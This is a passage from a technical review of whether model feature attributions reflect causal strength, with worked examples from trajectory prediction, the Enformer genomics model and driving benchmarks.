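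The interval also has to be narrow enough to exclude any effect that would matter. Suppose the company assigns discounts at random and 57.5% of customers renew in both groups. With 100 customers in each group, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about −14 to +14 percentage points, so the discount could still raise renewals by five points, as in the original example. With 10,000 in each group, the interval runs from about −1.4 to +1.4 points, and the company can rule out a five-point benefit.

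## Does a larger attribution mean a stronger cause?

Even if every feature in a model is known to cause the outcome, the features with larger attributions are not necessarily the stronger causes, because detecting an influence is easier than measuring it. Makansi and colleagues note that even where better prediction is good evidence of a causal influence, the size of the improvement does not always measure how strong the influence is. "Strength" also needs a definition, because it can mean the effect of one extra unit of the cause or the share of the differences between cases that the cause produces.

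### Effect size and spread

Suppose a model has learned exactly that y = 10a + b, where a and b are independent causes of y with standard deviations of 0.1 and 2. With the marginal value function, the attribution of a is 10 times the distance of a from its average, and the attribution of b is the distance of b from its average. Measured by standard deviation, the typical attribution is therefore 1 for a and 2 for b. So b ranks first, although raising a by one unit increases y ten times as much as raising b by one unit.

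The ranking does correctly show which input produces more of the variation in y. One unit is ten standard deviations of a, so a is almost never that far from its average, and most of the variation in y comes from b. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) gives the formula for a linear equation with independent causes. A cause X with coefficient α produces a share Var(αX)/Var(Y) of the outcome's variance, which would disappear if someone fixed X at one value. Here the shares are 1/5 for a and 4/5 for b.

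These shares depend on the population as well as the mechanism. In another population where a had a standard deviation of 0.5, its typical attribution would be 5 and it would rank first, even though the equation is the same. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a cause's factual influence, which depends on how much it actually varies, from its potential influence, which depends on the values that would make the most difference. They prefer to measure factual influence because data rarely show the effects of unusual values. Someone planning a new policy may care more about potential influence, since the policy could push a feature well outside its usual range.

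Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, ask whether a feature with ten times the Shapley value of another is ten times as important. In the example, b is twice as important as a by typical attribution, four times as important by explained variance, and a tenth as important by effect per unit. For independent features, Verdinelli and Wasserman's preferred measure is the rise in squared error after dropping a feature, divided by the feature's variance. It equals 1/0.01 = 100 for a and 4/4 = 1 for b, which are the squares of their coefficients.

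Dividing by the variance removes the influence of spread but makes the result depend on units. If someone records a in units a tenth as large, its coefficient falls from 10 to 1, and the two features tie. Attributions do not change with the units. To use either number for a practical decision, we also need to know how far each cause can be moved. In the original units, a programme that can raise a by 0.05 or b by 3 would raise y by 0.5 through a or by 3 through b.

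### Redundant features

Models that make identical predictions can split the credit between redundant features differently, as with the price listed in two currencies. If x₁ always equals x₂, the marginal value function gives x₁ all the credit in the model f = x₁ and half of it in f = (x₁ + x₂)/2. The split depends on the training procedure. Even if we know both features are causes, the data can't show how strong each one is, because x₁ never changes without x₂. The pair's total credit is the same in both models, so reporting one attribution for the pair avoids the arbitrary split.

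A conditional value function instead splits credit more evenly between correlated features. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where the features are standard normal and all three equal 1. If the features are independent, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, their attributions become 2.4 and 2.6, and both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1. Yet an extra unit of x₂ still raises the output by 2, and an extra unit of x₃ by 3.

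Some researchers think this sharing solves the problem of correlated features, since leave-one-out importance would give zero to each of two identical features. Verdinelli and Wasserman disagree. In one of their examples, only one of d identical features has a non-zero coefficient, β, in the equation for the outcome. If the features have variance 1, each gets a loss-based Shapley value of β²/d. With ten features and β = 1, the real cause gets 0.1 instead of the 1 it would get if the features were independent.

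Sharing can also inflate a feature's value. Suppose nine of the ten identical features have a coefficient of 1 and the tenth has a coefficient of zero. Together they explain a variance of 81, so each gets 8.1, including the tenth. Verdinelli and Wasserman's formula for this case, γ²d², would give the tenth feature 100, but this must be a mistake because the ten values have to sum to 81. Their conclusion still holds, since a feature with no influence gets a large value.

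### What it costs to drop a feature

A high Shapley value does not even show that a model would predict worse without the feature. In the earlier example by Ma and Tourani, a proxy, S, has a higher Shapley value than any of the outcome's three causes. The best model with all four features explains 75% of the outcome's variance. The best model without S also explains 75%, but the best model without one of the causes explains only 62.5%. An analyst who simplifies the model by dropping the lowest-ranked feature would therefore remove a cause and keep S, the only feature that could be dropped without making the predictions worse.

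Ma and Tourani's other example contains only real causes. A variable C has four equally likely values and influences two binary variables, A and B, which in turn influence the outcome T:

- A is usually 1 if C is 3 or 4, and usually 0 otherwise
- B is usually 1 if C is 2 or 4, and usually 0 otherwise
- T is usually 1 if A and B are equal, and usually 0 otherwise

The attributions divide the accuracy of the best possible predictions among the features. C, the indirect cause, gets 0.22, which is more than the direct causes A and B get combined (0.09 each). Dropping C does not lower the accuracy, because A and B already contain all of its information about T. Dropping A lowers the accuracy from 90% to 86%.

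Ma and Tourani use this as evidence that the size of a Shapley value need not match a variable's causal position. But C's high rank is defensible if strength means total effect. Setting C to 2 instead of 1 lowers the probability that T is 1 from 82% to 13%. Setting A to 1 instead of 0, while B varies as usual, raises that probability only from 47.5% to 52.5%. If B stays fixed at 0, however, the same change in A lowers it from 90% to 15%, so which cause is stronger depends on what else is held fixed. Ma and Tourani also note that their examples prove only that such mismatches are possible, not how common they are in real data.

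### Excluding a cause or randomising it

The loss of accuracy after dropping a feature has a clear meaning for prediction, but it can badly understate causal strength. Janzing and colleagues argue that the analyst should randomise the cause instead of excluding it. Their argument starts from a paradox that Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani described in 2008.

Suppose two series, X and Y, consist of zeros and ones. One coin flip decides whether both start at 0 or at 1. At each later step, each series copies the other's previous value, so Yₜ = Xₜ₋₁ and Xₜ = Yₜ₋₁. X completely determines Y's next value. But the last value of X was itself copied from an earlier value of Y, so the past of Y is enough to predict Y's next value perfectly. Transfer entropy from X to Y, which measures how much information the past of X adds about Y's next value beyond what the past of Y already provides, is therefore zero.

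We randomise X by replacing the value Y receives from it with a fresh coin flip. Y then matches X's actual last value only half the time. Janzing and colleagues define causal strength as the relative entropy between the original distribution and the one after this change, which measures how far apart the two are. Here the causal strength is 1 bit, the most that one binary variable can pass to another.

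They concede that this version of the example is somewhat unfair. No amount of observation could distinguish it from two series that ignore each other, each repeating its own last value. They therefore add copying errors, which allow the data to reveal that Y follows X. Their formulas give these values:

| Chance of a copying error | Strength by exclusion (transfer entropy) | Strength by randomisation |
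|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 1% | 0.06 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 0.99 bits |

As copying becomes more reliable, X determines Y more closely, but the exclusion measure falls towards zero because Y's past becomes a better substitute for X.

The same thing happens whenever a cause X is correlated with another cause Z. The two approaches compare the true probability of the outcome, P(y | x, z), with different alternatives:

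Excluding X: P(y | z) = Σ P(y | x′, z) × P(x′ | z)

Randomising X: Σ P(y | x′, z) × P(x′)

The sums run over the possible values x′ of the cause. After exclusion, the forecast still uses the information Z carries about X, whereas randomisation breaks the link between X and Z. Janzing and colleagues prove that, on their measure, strength by randomisation is never lower than strength by exclusion, and that the two are equal if X and Z are independent.

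In one of their examples, older people request a vaccine more often, but it also fails more often in them. Randomising means giving out the same number of doses by lottery, regardless of age or who wanted one. The strength of the vaccine's influence is then the difference between the infection probabilities for people of a given age who act on their own decision and those for people of the same age under the lottery.

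A marginal value function also randomises, but it randomises an input of the model, and this reflects the real influence only if the model has learned the real mechanism. In the error-free series, a model that copies the last value of X and a model that copies the value of Y from two steps back both predict perfectly. Randomising X ruins the first model's predictions but doesn't change the second's. With copying errors, the best model uses X, so randomising X does reflect its real influence. The choice between the two approaches may matter little in practice, as Makansi and colleagues found only a minor difference on their data.

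Randomisation has a drawback too, because it requires knowing the outcome for combinations of causes that may never occur. Janzing and colleagues assume this knowledge and acknowledge that it can't be obtained from observational data. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider a similar measure, the loss from dropping a feature if it were independent of all the others. They call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because estimates for rare combinations can be badly biased, and they recommend a version of leave-one-out.

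Randomising one cause at a time can also miss an influence entirely. Suppose a sender transmits one bit over three channels and the receiver takes a majority vote. Randomising any one channel changes nothing, because the other two outvote it, so each has a strength of zero even though together they have a strength of 1 bit. A Shapley value handles this case better. It would give each channel a third of the credit, because it also considers coalitions in which other channels are missing.

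How much credit X deserves for passing on information it received is a separate question. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that the strength measure was not meant to show a variable's contribution, and distinguishes between information a variable inherits from its causes and information that arises at the variable itself. In the copying series, X strongly influences Y but adds almost no new information. Janzing and colleagues likewise accept that the right measure may depend on its purpose.

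### One model, several kinds of effect

Even with a correct model and no redundant features, the attributions in one ranking can refer to different kinds of effect. The same is true of regression coefficients, and epidemiologists call the mistake of interpreting them all as the same kind of effect the "Table 2 fallacy", because the second table of a medical paper often lists all the coefficients from one model. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) explains the mistake with a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. In the paper's causal graph, age influences smoking, age and smoking both influence HIV infection, and all three influence stroke. A single regression includes all three features.

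| Feature | What its coefficient in the full model measures | Features needed to estimate its total effect |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | its total effect | HIV, smoking and age |
| Smoking | its effect except through HIV | smoking and age |
| Age | its effect except through smoking and HIV | age |

The model has to include smoking and age because they are confounders for HIV. But HIV is a mediator for smoking, so including it removes part of smoking's total effect. A SHAP ranking of this model would compare the total effect of HIV with only the direct effects of smoking and age, each multiplied by how much the feature varies. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, a review, traces the problem to the use of a single model, which adjusts every variable for the same set of others.

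Averaging over coalitions doesn't solve this. In the earlier chain X → M → Y, the loss-based Shapley value of X measures neither its total effect nor its direct effect. It averages what X explains by itself, which reflects the total effect, and what X adds after M, which reflects the direct effect of zero.

An unmeasured cause makes the comparison worse. Westreich and Greenland add a variable U that influences both smoking and stroke. The coefficient for HIV remains valid, because adjusting for smoking and age still blocks every noncausal path from HIV to stroke. But U now confounds the coefficient for smoking, and the coefficient for age is also biased because the model adjusts for smoking, a collider between age and U. One model can therefore give a sound estimate for one feature and misleading estimates for the others.

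The subscription simulation has the same conflict. To estimate the effect of ad spend, Dillon and colleagues have to control for usage and the last upgrade, but to estimate the total effect of sales calls they have to leave out interactions. When the causal graph is uncertain, they generally consider it safer to control for a feature, because wrongly omitting one tends to create false effects, while wrongly including one tends to hide or split real ones. That advice fails for colliders. In the diabetes example, controlling for the glucose reading made a large breakfast look protective.

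Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the effect of main interest, or fitting a separate model for each total effect and stating which kind of effect each estimate represents. *Reflection on modern methods*, which discusses the implications for machine learning, likewise says that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model. The stroke study would therefore need three models, and choosing their inputs requires knowing that smoking comes before HIV infection.

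## When does a zero attribution for a known cause reveal a fault in the model?

People can also use attributions to test a model against causal knowledge they already have. Makansi and colleagues argue that if a feature is known to influence the outcome but its Shapley value is close to zero, the model has failed. For example, pedestrians step aside for one another, so a model that predicts where someone will walk should take the people nearby into account.

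Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The known cause influences the outcome in the cases under study.
2. It provides information about the outcome that the other inputs do not.
3. If the model used this information, the attribution would be clearly above zero.
4. The attribution is near zero.

The conclusion is that the model fails to use information that would improve its predictions. If one of the first three premises is false, the zero has another explanation:

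| False premise | Other explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The cause acts in these data | an inactive cause | The recording shows an almost empty square, where nobody has to step aside |
| It adds information | redundancy | The walker has already begun to step aside, so the walker's own path reveals the detour |
| The attribution would register its use | an insensitive measure | Neighbours matter in one case in a hundred, and the average over all cases hides this |

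The conclusion follows from the last three premises alone, so the argument also works for a feature that predicts the outcome without causing it, such as bug reports in the subscription example. Causal knowledge is still useful because it gives us a reason, independent of any trained model, to believe the second premise. Under faithfulness, one of the assumptions behind Granger's test, a direct cause always adds some information to the other inputs, though perhaps too little to matter.

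### Pedestrians, drivers and basketball players

Many models that predict movement have a component that processes the paths of neighbours, the other people or vehicles in the scene. Developers partly credit this component for the models' accuracy. Makansi and colleagues tested that claim on Social-STGCNN, PECNet and Trajectron++. They also built Trajectron++Edge, a stronger variant of Trajectron++. Trajectron++ merges all neighbours of one type, such as all pedestrians, before relating them to the target, the person or vehicle whose path it predicts. Trajectron++Edge relates each neighbour to the target separately and has an extra layer for processing the target's own past.

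They used four datasets:

- ETH-UCY, with 1,536 pedestrians in five outdoor scenes
- the Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD), with over 11,000 pedestrians, cyclists, cars and other road users on a university campus
- nuScenes, with over 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long
- SportVU, with the movements of the ten players and the ball in NBA basketball games

The attributions are loss-based, so they divide the accuracy of the predicted path among the inputs. The method drops the target's own past by replacing it with the path of someone standing still, and drops a neighbour by cutting its connection to the target in the model's graph of the scene. This is a baseline value function, so it needs no random draws or retraining.

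Averaging a neighbour's attribution over a dataset makes no sense, because each scene has different neighbours. Makansi and colleagues therefore take the largest neighbour attribution in each case and average these maxima. They call the result the social interaction score:

score = E[ maxⱼ φ(xⱼ) ]

where j runs over the neighbours in a case, and φ is positive if a neighbour improves the prediction. If the neighbours have attributions of 0.3, 0 and −0.1 in one case and 0.1 and −0.2 in another, the score is the average of 0.3 and 0.1, which is 0.2. They chose the maximum because usually only a few neighbours influence the target.

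A score of zero shows that no neighbour helped the prediction on average, which is enough for the argument about a faulty model. Makansi and colleagues go too far when they say it means the model uses none of the neighbours. Attributions of 0 and −0.4 also give a maximum of 0, although the second neighbour affected the prediction by making it worse.

The null control was a random agent, taken from another time or scene and added to each scene. The target never met this agent, so the agent can't have influenced the target's path and should receive no attribution.

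On ETH-UCY, SDD and nuScenes, the target's own past received by far the largest attribution. The social interaction score was close to zero and almost the same as the random agent's, even though the comparison slightly favoured real neighbours, because the largest of several noisy values tends to be above zero by chance. On the basketball data, the target's past still ranked first, but neighbours contributed substantially, and far more than a random agent did.

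A simpler test gave the same result. The next table shows each model's error with and without neighbours. Each model predicts several possible paths, and the error is the average distance between the actual path and the closest predicted one.

| Model | ETH-UCY | SDD | nuScenes | SportVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 0.45 → 0.45 | – | – | – |
| PECNet | – | 9.29 → 9.28 | – | 7.95 → 9.78 |
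| Trajectron++ | 0.30 → 0.31 | 1.35 → 1.35 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 4.86 → 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 → 0.30 | 1.39 → 1.39 | 0.26 → 0.26 | 4.78 → 7.49 |

PECNet's errors on SDD are in pixels, so they cannot be compared with the other models' errors. On the basketball data, removing the neighbours raised the error by 23% for PECNet, 36% for Trajectron++ and 57% for the stronger variant. On nuScenes, the variant had about half the error of the original, but none of this improvement depended on the neighbours.

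Individual basketball scenes show the same contrast. In one, the target's own past contributed most to the prediction and the other players contributed little. In another, a counterattack, the ball and three players improved the prediction, while the target's past contributed little. A player running the opposite way made the prediction worse.

### What the basketball data rule out

The basketball data serve as a positive control, a case in which an input should receive a clear attribution. Without one, the near-zero scores would be hard to interpret, because a model that ignores all neighbours passes the random-agent test automatically, and so does a method that gives every neighbour zero. The basketball result shows that these architectures can learn to use neighbours and that the measure detects this when they do. *Who Walks With You Matters* (2024), a paper on a later model, similarly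 reports an exceptionally high contribution from interactions on NBA data compared with pedestrian scenes.

The positive control also shows that one measure doesn't work. When Makansi and colleagues removed the other players, PECNet's average error rose by 23%, but its error at the final position stayed at 17.38. PECNet apparently predicts the end of the path without using the neighbours. If so, its final error can't be used to detect their influence in any dataset. Its final error on SDD was 15.93 with and without neighbours, but this may only reflect the model's design, so it doesn't establish that the model ignores them.

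Scoring only the closest of several predicted paths can also hide an influence. Suppose a model always predicts one path to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. Information that a neighbour blocks the left side should make the right-hand path more probable, but it would not change the closest path. The negative log-likelihood avoids this problem because it depends on the probability the model gave to the actual path. Removing neighbours changed this measure by at most 0.02 for both Trajectron++ versions on the pedestrian and driving data. But Social-STGCNN's result on ETH-UCY worsened from −1.05 to −0.95, although its distance errors did not change, so that model may have made some use of neighbours.

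Some of the increase in error on the basketball data may instead come from unfamiliarity, since a court with only one player never occurs in the training data. The positive control still holds, because removing the other players wouldn't affect a model that ignored them. But the 57% may overstate how much useful information the other players provide.

Dropping players can create unfamiliar scenes, which is one reason to try a different way of dropping them. Another is that Janzing and colleagues argue for measuring causal strength by randomising a cause, not by excluding it. Makansi and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values of Trajectron++Edge on the basketball data, replacing dropped players with random players from other games and averaging over several replacements. The values changed little and led to the same conclusions.

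However, they report this check only for basketball, where neighbours clearly matter, and not for the datasets with scores near zero. Both versions also keep the trained model fixed, whereas the exclusion that Janzing and colleagues criticise compares the best possible predictions.

The random agent is also an imperfect null control, as acknowledged in a footnote in the published version of the study. If the random agent stands in the target's way, a good model should predict a detour. The real target made no detour, so the prediction gets worse and the agent receives a negative attribution. The fix proposed in the footnote is to place random agents only where they are not close to the target.

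### Poor models or little interaction?

The positive control tests the measure and the architectures, but it doesn't show whether the pedestrian and driving data contain information about interactions that the models missed. Makansi and colleagues blame the models in their abstract, calling them "unable to reason about interactions" on the standard datasets. Elsewhere they blame the data, saying that these datasets are poorly suited to testing whether models learn interactions.

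The published version (2022) adds a discussion of why basketball is different. Interactions are rarer in the pedestrian data, where simply extending the current movement in a straight line predicts most paths well. The interactions also differ in kind, because pedestrians mostly walk to their destinations and react to others only to avoid collisions, whereas reacting to others is essential to basketball.

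Independent evidence indicates that the known cause is active in the pedestrian data. Karamouzas, Skinner and Guy (2014) studied recordings of 1,146 people from four of the five ETH-UCY scenes in *Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions*. For each pair of people, they calculated the time until the two would collide if both kept the same speed and direction. They then randomized the times in each person's path to create artificial pairs who could not have reacted to each other. Real pairs were much less likely than artificial ones to be close to a collision, so people were avoiding each other. The strength of this avoidance fell with the square of the time to collision and was undetectable beyond about 2.4 seconds.

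This supports the first premise but not necessarily the second. Models for these data usually see the last 3.2 seconds of a path and predict the next 4.8. If two people are one second from a collision, they have probably started to turn, so a model can detect the turn from their own paths. If they are four seconds away, they have probably not reacted yet, and a model can predict the detour only from the neighbour's position. Karamouzas and colleagues do not measure how often people have yet to react when the prediction begins, or how large their detours are in those cases.

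Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, tested whether neighbours add useful information. They first showed that assuming everyone keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction gave an average error of 0.39 metres on these scenes, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 for two leading neural networks. They then trained two networks in three versions: without neighbours, with the past paths of the 12 nearest neighbours, and with those neighbours' true future paths, which would not be available in a real forecast. The table gives average errors in metres.

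| Network | No neighbours | Neighbours' past | Neighbours' true future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward network | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| RED, a leading model at the time | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

If neighbours strongly influenced people's paths and were merely hard to predict, knowing the neighbours' future positions should have improved the predictions. It did not, which suggests that their influence on the average path is small. But the table also shows that the networks got worse with extra inputs. Extra inputs can't make the best possible prediction worse, so the networks were not making the best use of their data. In one example, a network that received the neighbours' future positions still predicted a path straight into people who were standing still. Schöller and colleagues therefore leave open whether interactions are unpredictable or have little effect on average.

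Two further experiments in the published version by Makansi and colleagues have the same limitation. In one, they retrained Trajectron++ on ETH-UCY without any neighbours, which is closer to Granger's comparison than removing neighbours from a trained model. The average error was 0.30 with or without neighbours, and in one of the five scenes it fell from 0.61 to 0.58 without them. In the other, the model had to learn which neighbours were connected to the target. On the one scene tested, its error was 0.31 or 0.32, depending on the settings, and fell to 0.30 when they cut the learned connections. These results make it less likely that an unlucky training run explains the zeros, but they can't show that a better model would also get no benefit from neighbours.

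If a model with access to neighbours predicted better than the best model without them, that would be more informative than another failure, because it would show that the data contain usable information the earlier models missed. There is a hint of this for nuScenes. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) reports that two newer models lose accuracy on that dataset when their neighbours are removed, though neither was retrained without them.

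Several tests could show whether a zero attribution comes from a poor model or from data with little interaction. The easiest is to analyse only the moments when someone is on course for a collision. Suppose using neighbours would reduce the error by 0.3 metres in 2% of cases and not at all in the rest. The average improvement would be 0.006 metres, which could disappear when errors are rounded to two decimal places, even though those 2% may be the cases where a robot or a car would hit someone. If neighbours also have no attribution in the collision-course moments, the rarity of interactions can't explain the zero.

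A researcher could also add interactions of known strength to the pedestrian data. Karamouzas and colleagues published a simulation in which people avoid each other according to the measured law. The researcher could replace a known share of the real paths with simulated ones, retrain the same models and see how common and how large the detours must be before neighbours score higher than a random agent. If the models detect simulated interactions that are as rare and weak as the real ones, a zero on the original data suggests that neighbours add little there. If the models miss them, the zero shows that the models are too weak for these data. The researcher could also train the models on increasingly large samples. If neighbours help only with more data, the information was present but the original training set was too small for the model to learn it.

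Until someone runs such tests, the results for pedestrians show only that the models Makansi and colleagues trained gained almost nothing from neighbours, despite their developers' claims. To call this a failure of the models, we would also need to know that they could have gained more. That depends on the second premise, which the study does not establish.

### Enhancers that a genetic model underrates

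The argument that the model is at fault is stronger when an experiment has measured the known cause's effect. Genetics provides an example. A gene's activity depends on its promoter, the stretch of DNA where the gene begins, and on enhancers, which can raise the gene's activity from tens of thousands of DNA letters away. Enformer, a neural network, predicts gene activity from a sequence of about 196,000 letters, which is long enough to contain many distant enhancers.

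*Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions*, the paper that introduced Enformer, calculated gradient × input attributions for several genes. The attributions highlighted enhancers more than 20,000 DNA letters from the gene, and the paper took this as a sign that Enformer was using the right regions.

Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023), in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, compared Enformer's predictions with laboratory experiments in which biologists had silenced individual enhancers and measured the change in gene activity. Karollus and colleagues imitated the silencing by shuffling the 2,000 letters around each enhancer, running Enformer on the altered sequence, and averaging over 25 shuffles. For the 522 enhancers with a confirmed effect, the median change was about 20% in the experiments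 and about 4% in Enformer's predictions.

The first premise holds here, because silencing these enhancers in experiments changed gene activity. The laboratory results also give a standard for judging whether an attribution is small. An attribution map can still highlight an enhancer with a predicted effect of 4%, but that effect is only a fifth of the measured one. The real gap may be somewhat smaller, because an enhancer counts as confirmed only if its measured effect stands out from the noise, which favours overestimates. This bias would have to be very large to explain a fivefold difference.

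Promoters provide the positive control. In an experiment that combined a thousand promoters with a thousand enhancers, Enformer's predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.81 for promoter strength but only 0.14 for enhancer strength. The experiment used small rings of DNA, which are unlike the sequences Enformer was trained on, so the enhancers in their natural positions are better evidence.

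In another test, Karollus and colleagues moved confirmed enhancers to different positions in the input sequence. The median predicted effect was about 1% at the outer edge, 10% within 10,000 letters of the gene, and 16% at 3,000 letters. Enformer can therefore respond to these enhancers, and the test can detect that response, but the model underestimates their effect when they are far away.

An inactive cause might still explain part of the pattern. The outer two-thirds of the input sequence added only about 1% to the variation in gene activity that Enformer could explain. Most strong enhancers lie close to their genes, and *Modeling nascent transcription from chromatin landscape and structure with CLASTER* argues that gene regulation is mainly local. But the outer two-thirds contain about a quarter of the confirmed enhancers, and local regulation can't explain why the model underestimates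 enhancers with a measured effect.

Redundancy is harder to dismiss when the question is how well Enformer predicts the activity of natural genes. Enformer learned from differences between genes in the human and mouse genomes, where promoters and enhancers evolved together. If a gene's promoter already indicates how active the gene is, a model might predict well while making little use of the enhancers. Low attributions would then not reveal a way to improve those predictions. But the comparison with laboratory results reveals a fault whether or not using enhancers more would improve predictions for natural genes. It tests whether the model correctly predicts what happens when someone disables an enhancer, and the model does not, however well it predicts natural genes. A doctor who wants to know the effect of a rare mutation in a distant enhancer needs this kind of prediction.

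Karollus and colleagues suspect that the model cannot distinguish the distant sequences that affect a gene from those that don't. Sequences that look like enhancers are about equally common at every distance from a gene, but the share that influence the gene falls with distance. Suppose one in ten such sequences changes a gene's activity by 20% and the others do nothing. A model that can't distinguish them would minimise its squared error by predicting a 2% change for each. Its predictions would be right on average, but it would underestimate the effect of every real enhancer and predict an effect for sequences that have none. More data of the same kind might not solve this, so Karollus and colleagues suggest adding other kinds, including experiments that alter DNA and measurements of which parts of the folded genome touch.

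## Do attributions single out the causes that people have labelled?

Biologists can silence an enhancer and measure the effect, but researchers can't rerun real traffic with a cyclist removed. To compare driving models with known causes, they have asked people which road users mattered, or measured effects in simulators, where the same scene can be run twice.

### Labels from five people

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of traffic scenes recorded by self-driving cars. Labellers watched 20-second clips and marked every agent (car, cyclist or pedestrian) whose presence would influence how a human drove the recording car. Five people labelled each clip, and the researchers counted an agent as causal if even one person marked it, because they wanted to be confident that the remaining agents were irrelevant. On average,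 13% of the agents in a scene were labelled causal. Most of these got all five votes, but 24% got only one.

Roelofs and colleagues then deleted agents from the scenes and measured how the errors changed for six versions of three forecasting models. If the deleted agents had no influence, the car would have driven the same way without them, so a good model's forecast should stay the same. In the best-known result, deleting all the non-causal agents changed the error by 25 to 38%.

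That figure averages absolute changes, so it is easy to misread. Suppose a deletion raises the error from 0.4 to 0.5 metres in one scene and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.3 in another. The average error stays at 0.4 metres, but the average absolute change is 0.1 metres, or 25%. The table shows both measures, with ranges over the six versions.

| Deleted agents | Average absolute change per scene | Rise in average error |
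|---|---|---|
| All non-causal agents | 25–38% | 2–8% |
| As many non-causal agents as there are causal ones | 8–16% | 1% or less |
| All causal agents | 26–42% | 8–13% |

The average error barely rose when the researchers removed the non-causal agents. When they removed equal numbers of each kind, removing causal agents had a much larger effect. The models therefore distinguished labelled causes from other agents to some extent. Distance could explain part of this, because causal agents were 28 metres from the car on average, compared with 49 metres for all agents.

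The models still changed many forecasts that should have stayed the same. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that some models use parked cars instead of the map to locate the road, and that nearly empty scenes were rare in training. If so, the test partly measures how models perform on unfamiliar scenes, a problem it shares with deletion tests on images.

Some scenes are also harder than others. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) used the same labels to find the 15% of scenes with the most non-causal agents, and hid those agents. For four models, the error at the end of the path was 21 to 27% higher than in ordinary scenes. But it was also 12% higher for a simple model that never sees other agents, so hiding them cannot explain the whole increase.

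### What would have happened otherwise

Deleting a causal agent creates a different problem, because the model's prediction is still compared with what happened when the agent was present. If a car brakes for a cyclist and we delete the cyclist, a good model should predict that the car drives on, but the recording still shows it braking. The better the model captures the cyclist's influence, the larger its measured error. A rise in error after deleting a cause is therefore evidence that the model responds to that cause, not that its prediction is wrong.

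Even so, when Roelofs and colleagues deleted the agents labelled causal, the error of one model, MultiPath++, fell in 43% of scenes. Some of those agents may have had no influence at the time, because the labels apply to a whole clip and each test scene is only a nine-second excerpt from one.

A simulator can provide the path that the recording lacks. In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) simulated groups of 8 to 18 pedestrians who avoid collisions on the way to their goals. They removed one pedestrian, ran the scene again and measured how far the target pedestrian's path moved on average. The simulator has no random variation, so any difference between the two runs is an effect of the removal. They then removed the same pedestrian from the input of six forecasting models and compared the change in each model's forecast with the true effect.

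| Removed pedestrian | Average error in the predicted effect, across models |
|---|---|
| No real effect on the target | 0.02–0.05 |
| Real effect, and visible to the target at some point | 0.33–0.72 |
| Real effect, but never visible to the target | 0.35–0.72 |

Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the models are already fairly robust to irrelevant pedestrians, and that their main problem is underestimating real causes. The errors were largest for indirect causes, such as an elderly pedestrian who makes someone else step into the target's way.

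The underestimates are more informative than the first row of the table, because a model that ignored every neighbour would also do almost perfectly on that row. The small errors in that row are compatible with the findings of Roelofs and colleagues, who deleted many agents at once and found much less sensitivity when they deleted fewer.

The simulated effects are only as realistic as the simulator. When Rahimi and colleagues used it to forecast the paths of real pedestrians, its average error was 1.28 metres, compared with 0.51 for AutoBots, one of the forecasting models. But the simulated effects seem to partly resemble real ones. Training AutoBots to rank simulated pedestrians by their effects, as well as training it normally, reduced its error on real pedestrians from 0.517 to 0.494 metres. When this combined training used only a quarter of the real data, the error was 0.516 metres.

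Researchers have no such second run for real traffic. The benchmark in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) therefore uses a driving simulator too, and runs each scene three times with different actions and events. Simulators trained on real recordings might eventually allow researchers to rerun real scenes, but the simulated vehicles can respond badly to a vehicle that the simulator doesn't control. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) made the recording car repeat its real path while a learned simulator moved the other vehicles. In one scene, the car stopped at a yellow light and the simulated vehicle behind drove into it. Realism fell noticeably in about a quarter of 4,393 scenes. The agents that people had labelled as causes were more sensitive to the change than the agents in the standard evaluation, so reruns of this kind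 may be least reliable for the agents that matter most in a study of causes.

### Where labels and measured effects disagree

Rahimi and colleagues criticise the human labels for missing indirect causes, but this was partly deliberate. If the first car in a queue of five brakes, the recording car may eventually have to brake too, but Roelofs and colleagues expected labellers to mark only the car directly in front. The labels are therefore closer to direct effects, while rerunning a scene in the simulator measures total effects. An attribution that credits the first car would be counted as wrong when compared with the labels, even though it would be correct according to the simulation.

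Rahimi and colleagues also criticise the robustness test for deleting agents as a group when people label them individually. In the simulator, the target often changed its path when more than two individually irrelevant neighbours disappeared together. A model that changes its forecast in such a case may be correct, but the test counts the change as a lack of robustness. They write that this exaggerates the models' robustness, but their example implies that it makes the models look less robust than they are.

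Removing one agent at a time can also hide a cause. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, describe a car that is waiting to turn left while two other cars approach. If either approaching car were removed, the driver would still have to wait for the other, so this test suggests that neither matters. The researchers instead start with an empty road and add one car at a time, which shows that each is enough to make the driver wait. A Shapley value would also detect both. If waiting counts as 1 and driving on as 0, each car adds 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, so each contributes 1/2 on average.

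Adding agents one at a time has the opposite weakness. It misses an agent that affects the target only through another agent. The elderly pedestrian, for example, would have no effect on the target in an otherwise empty square.

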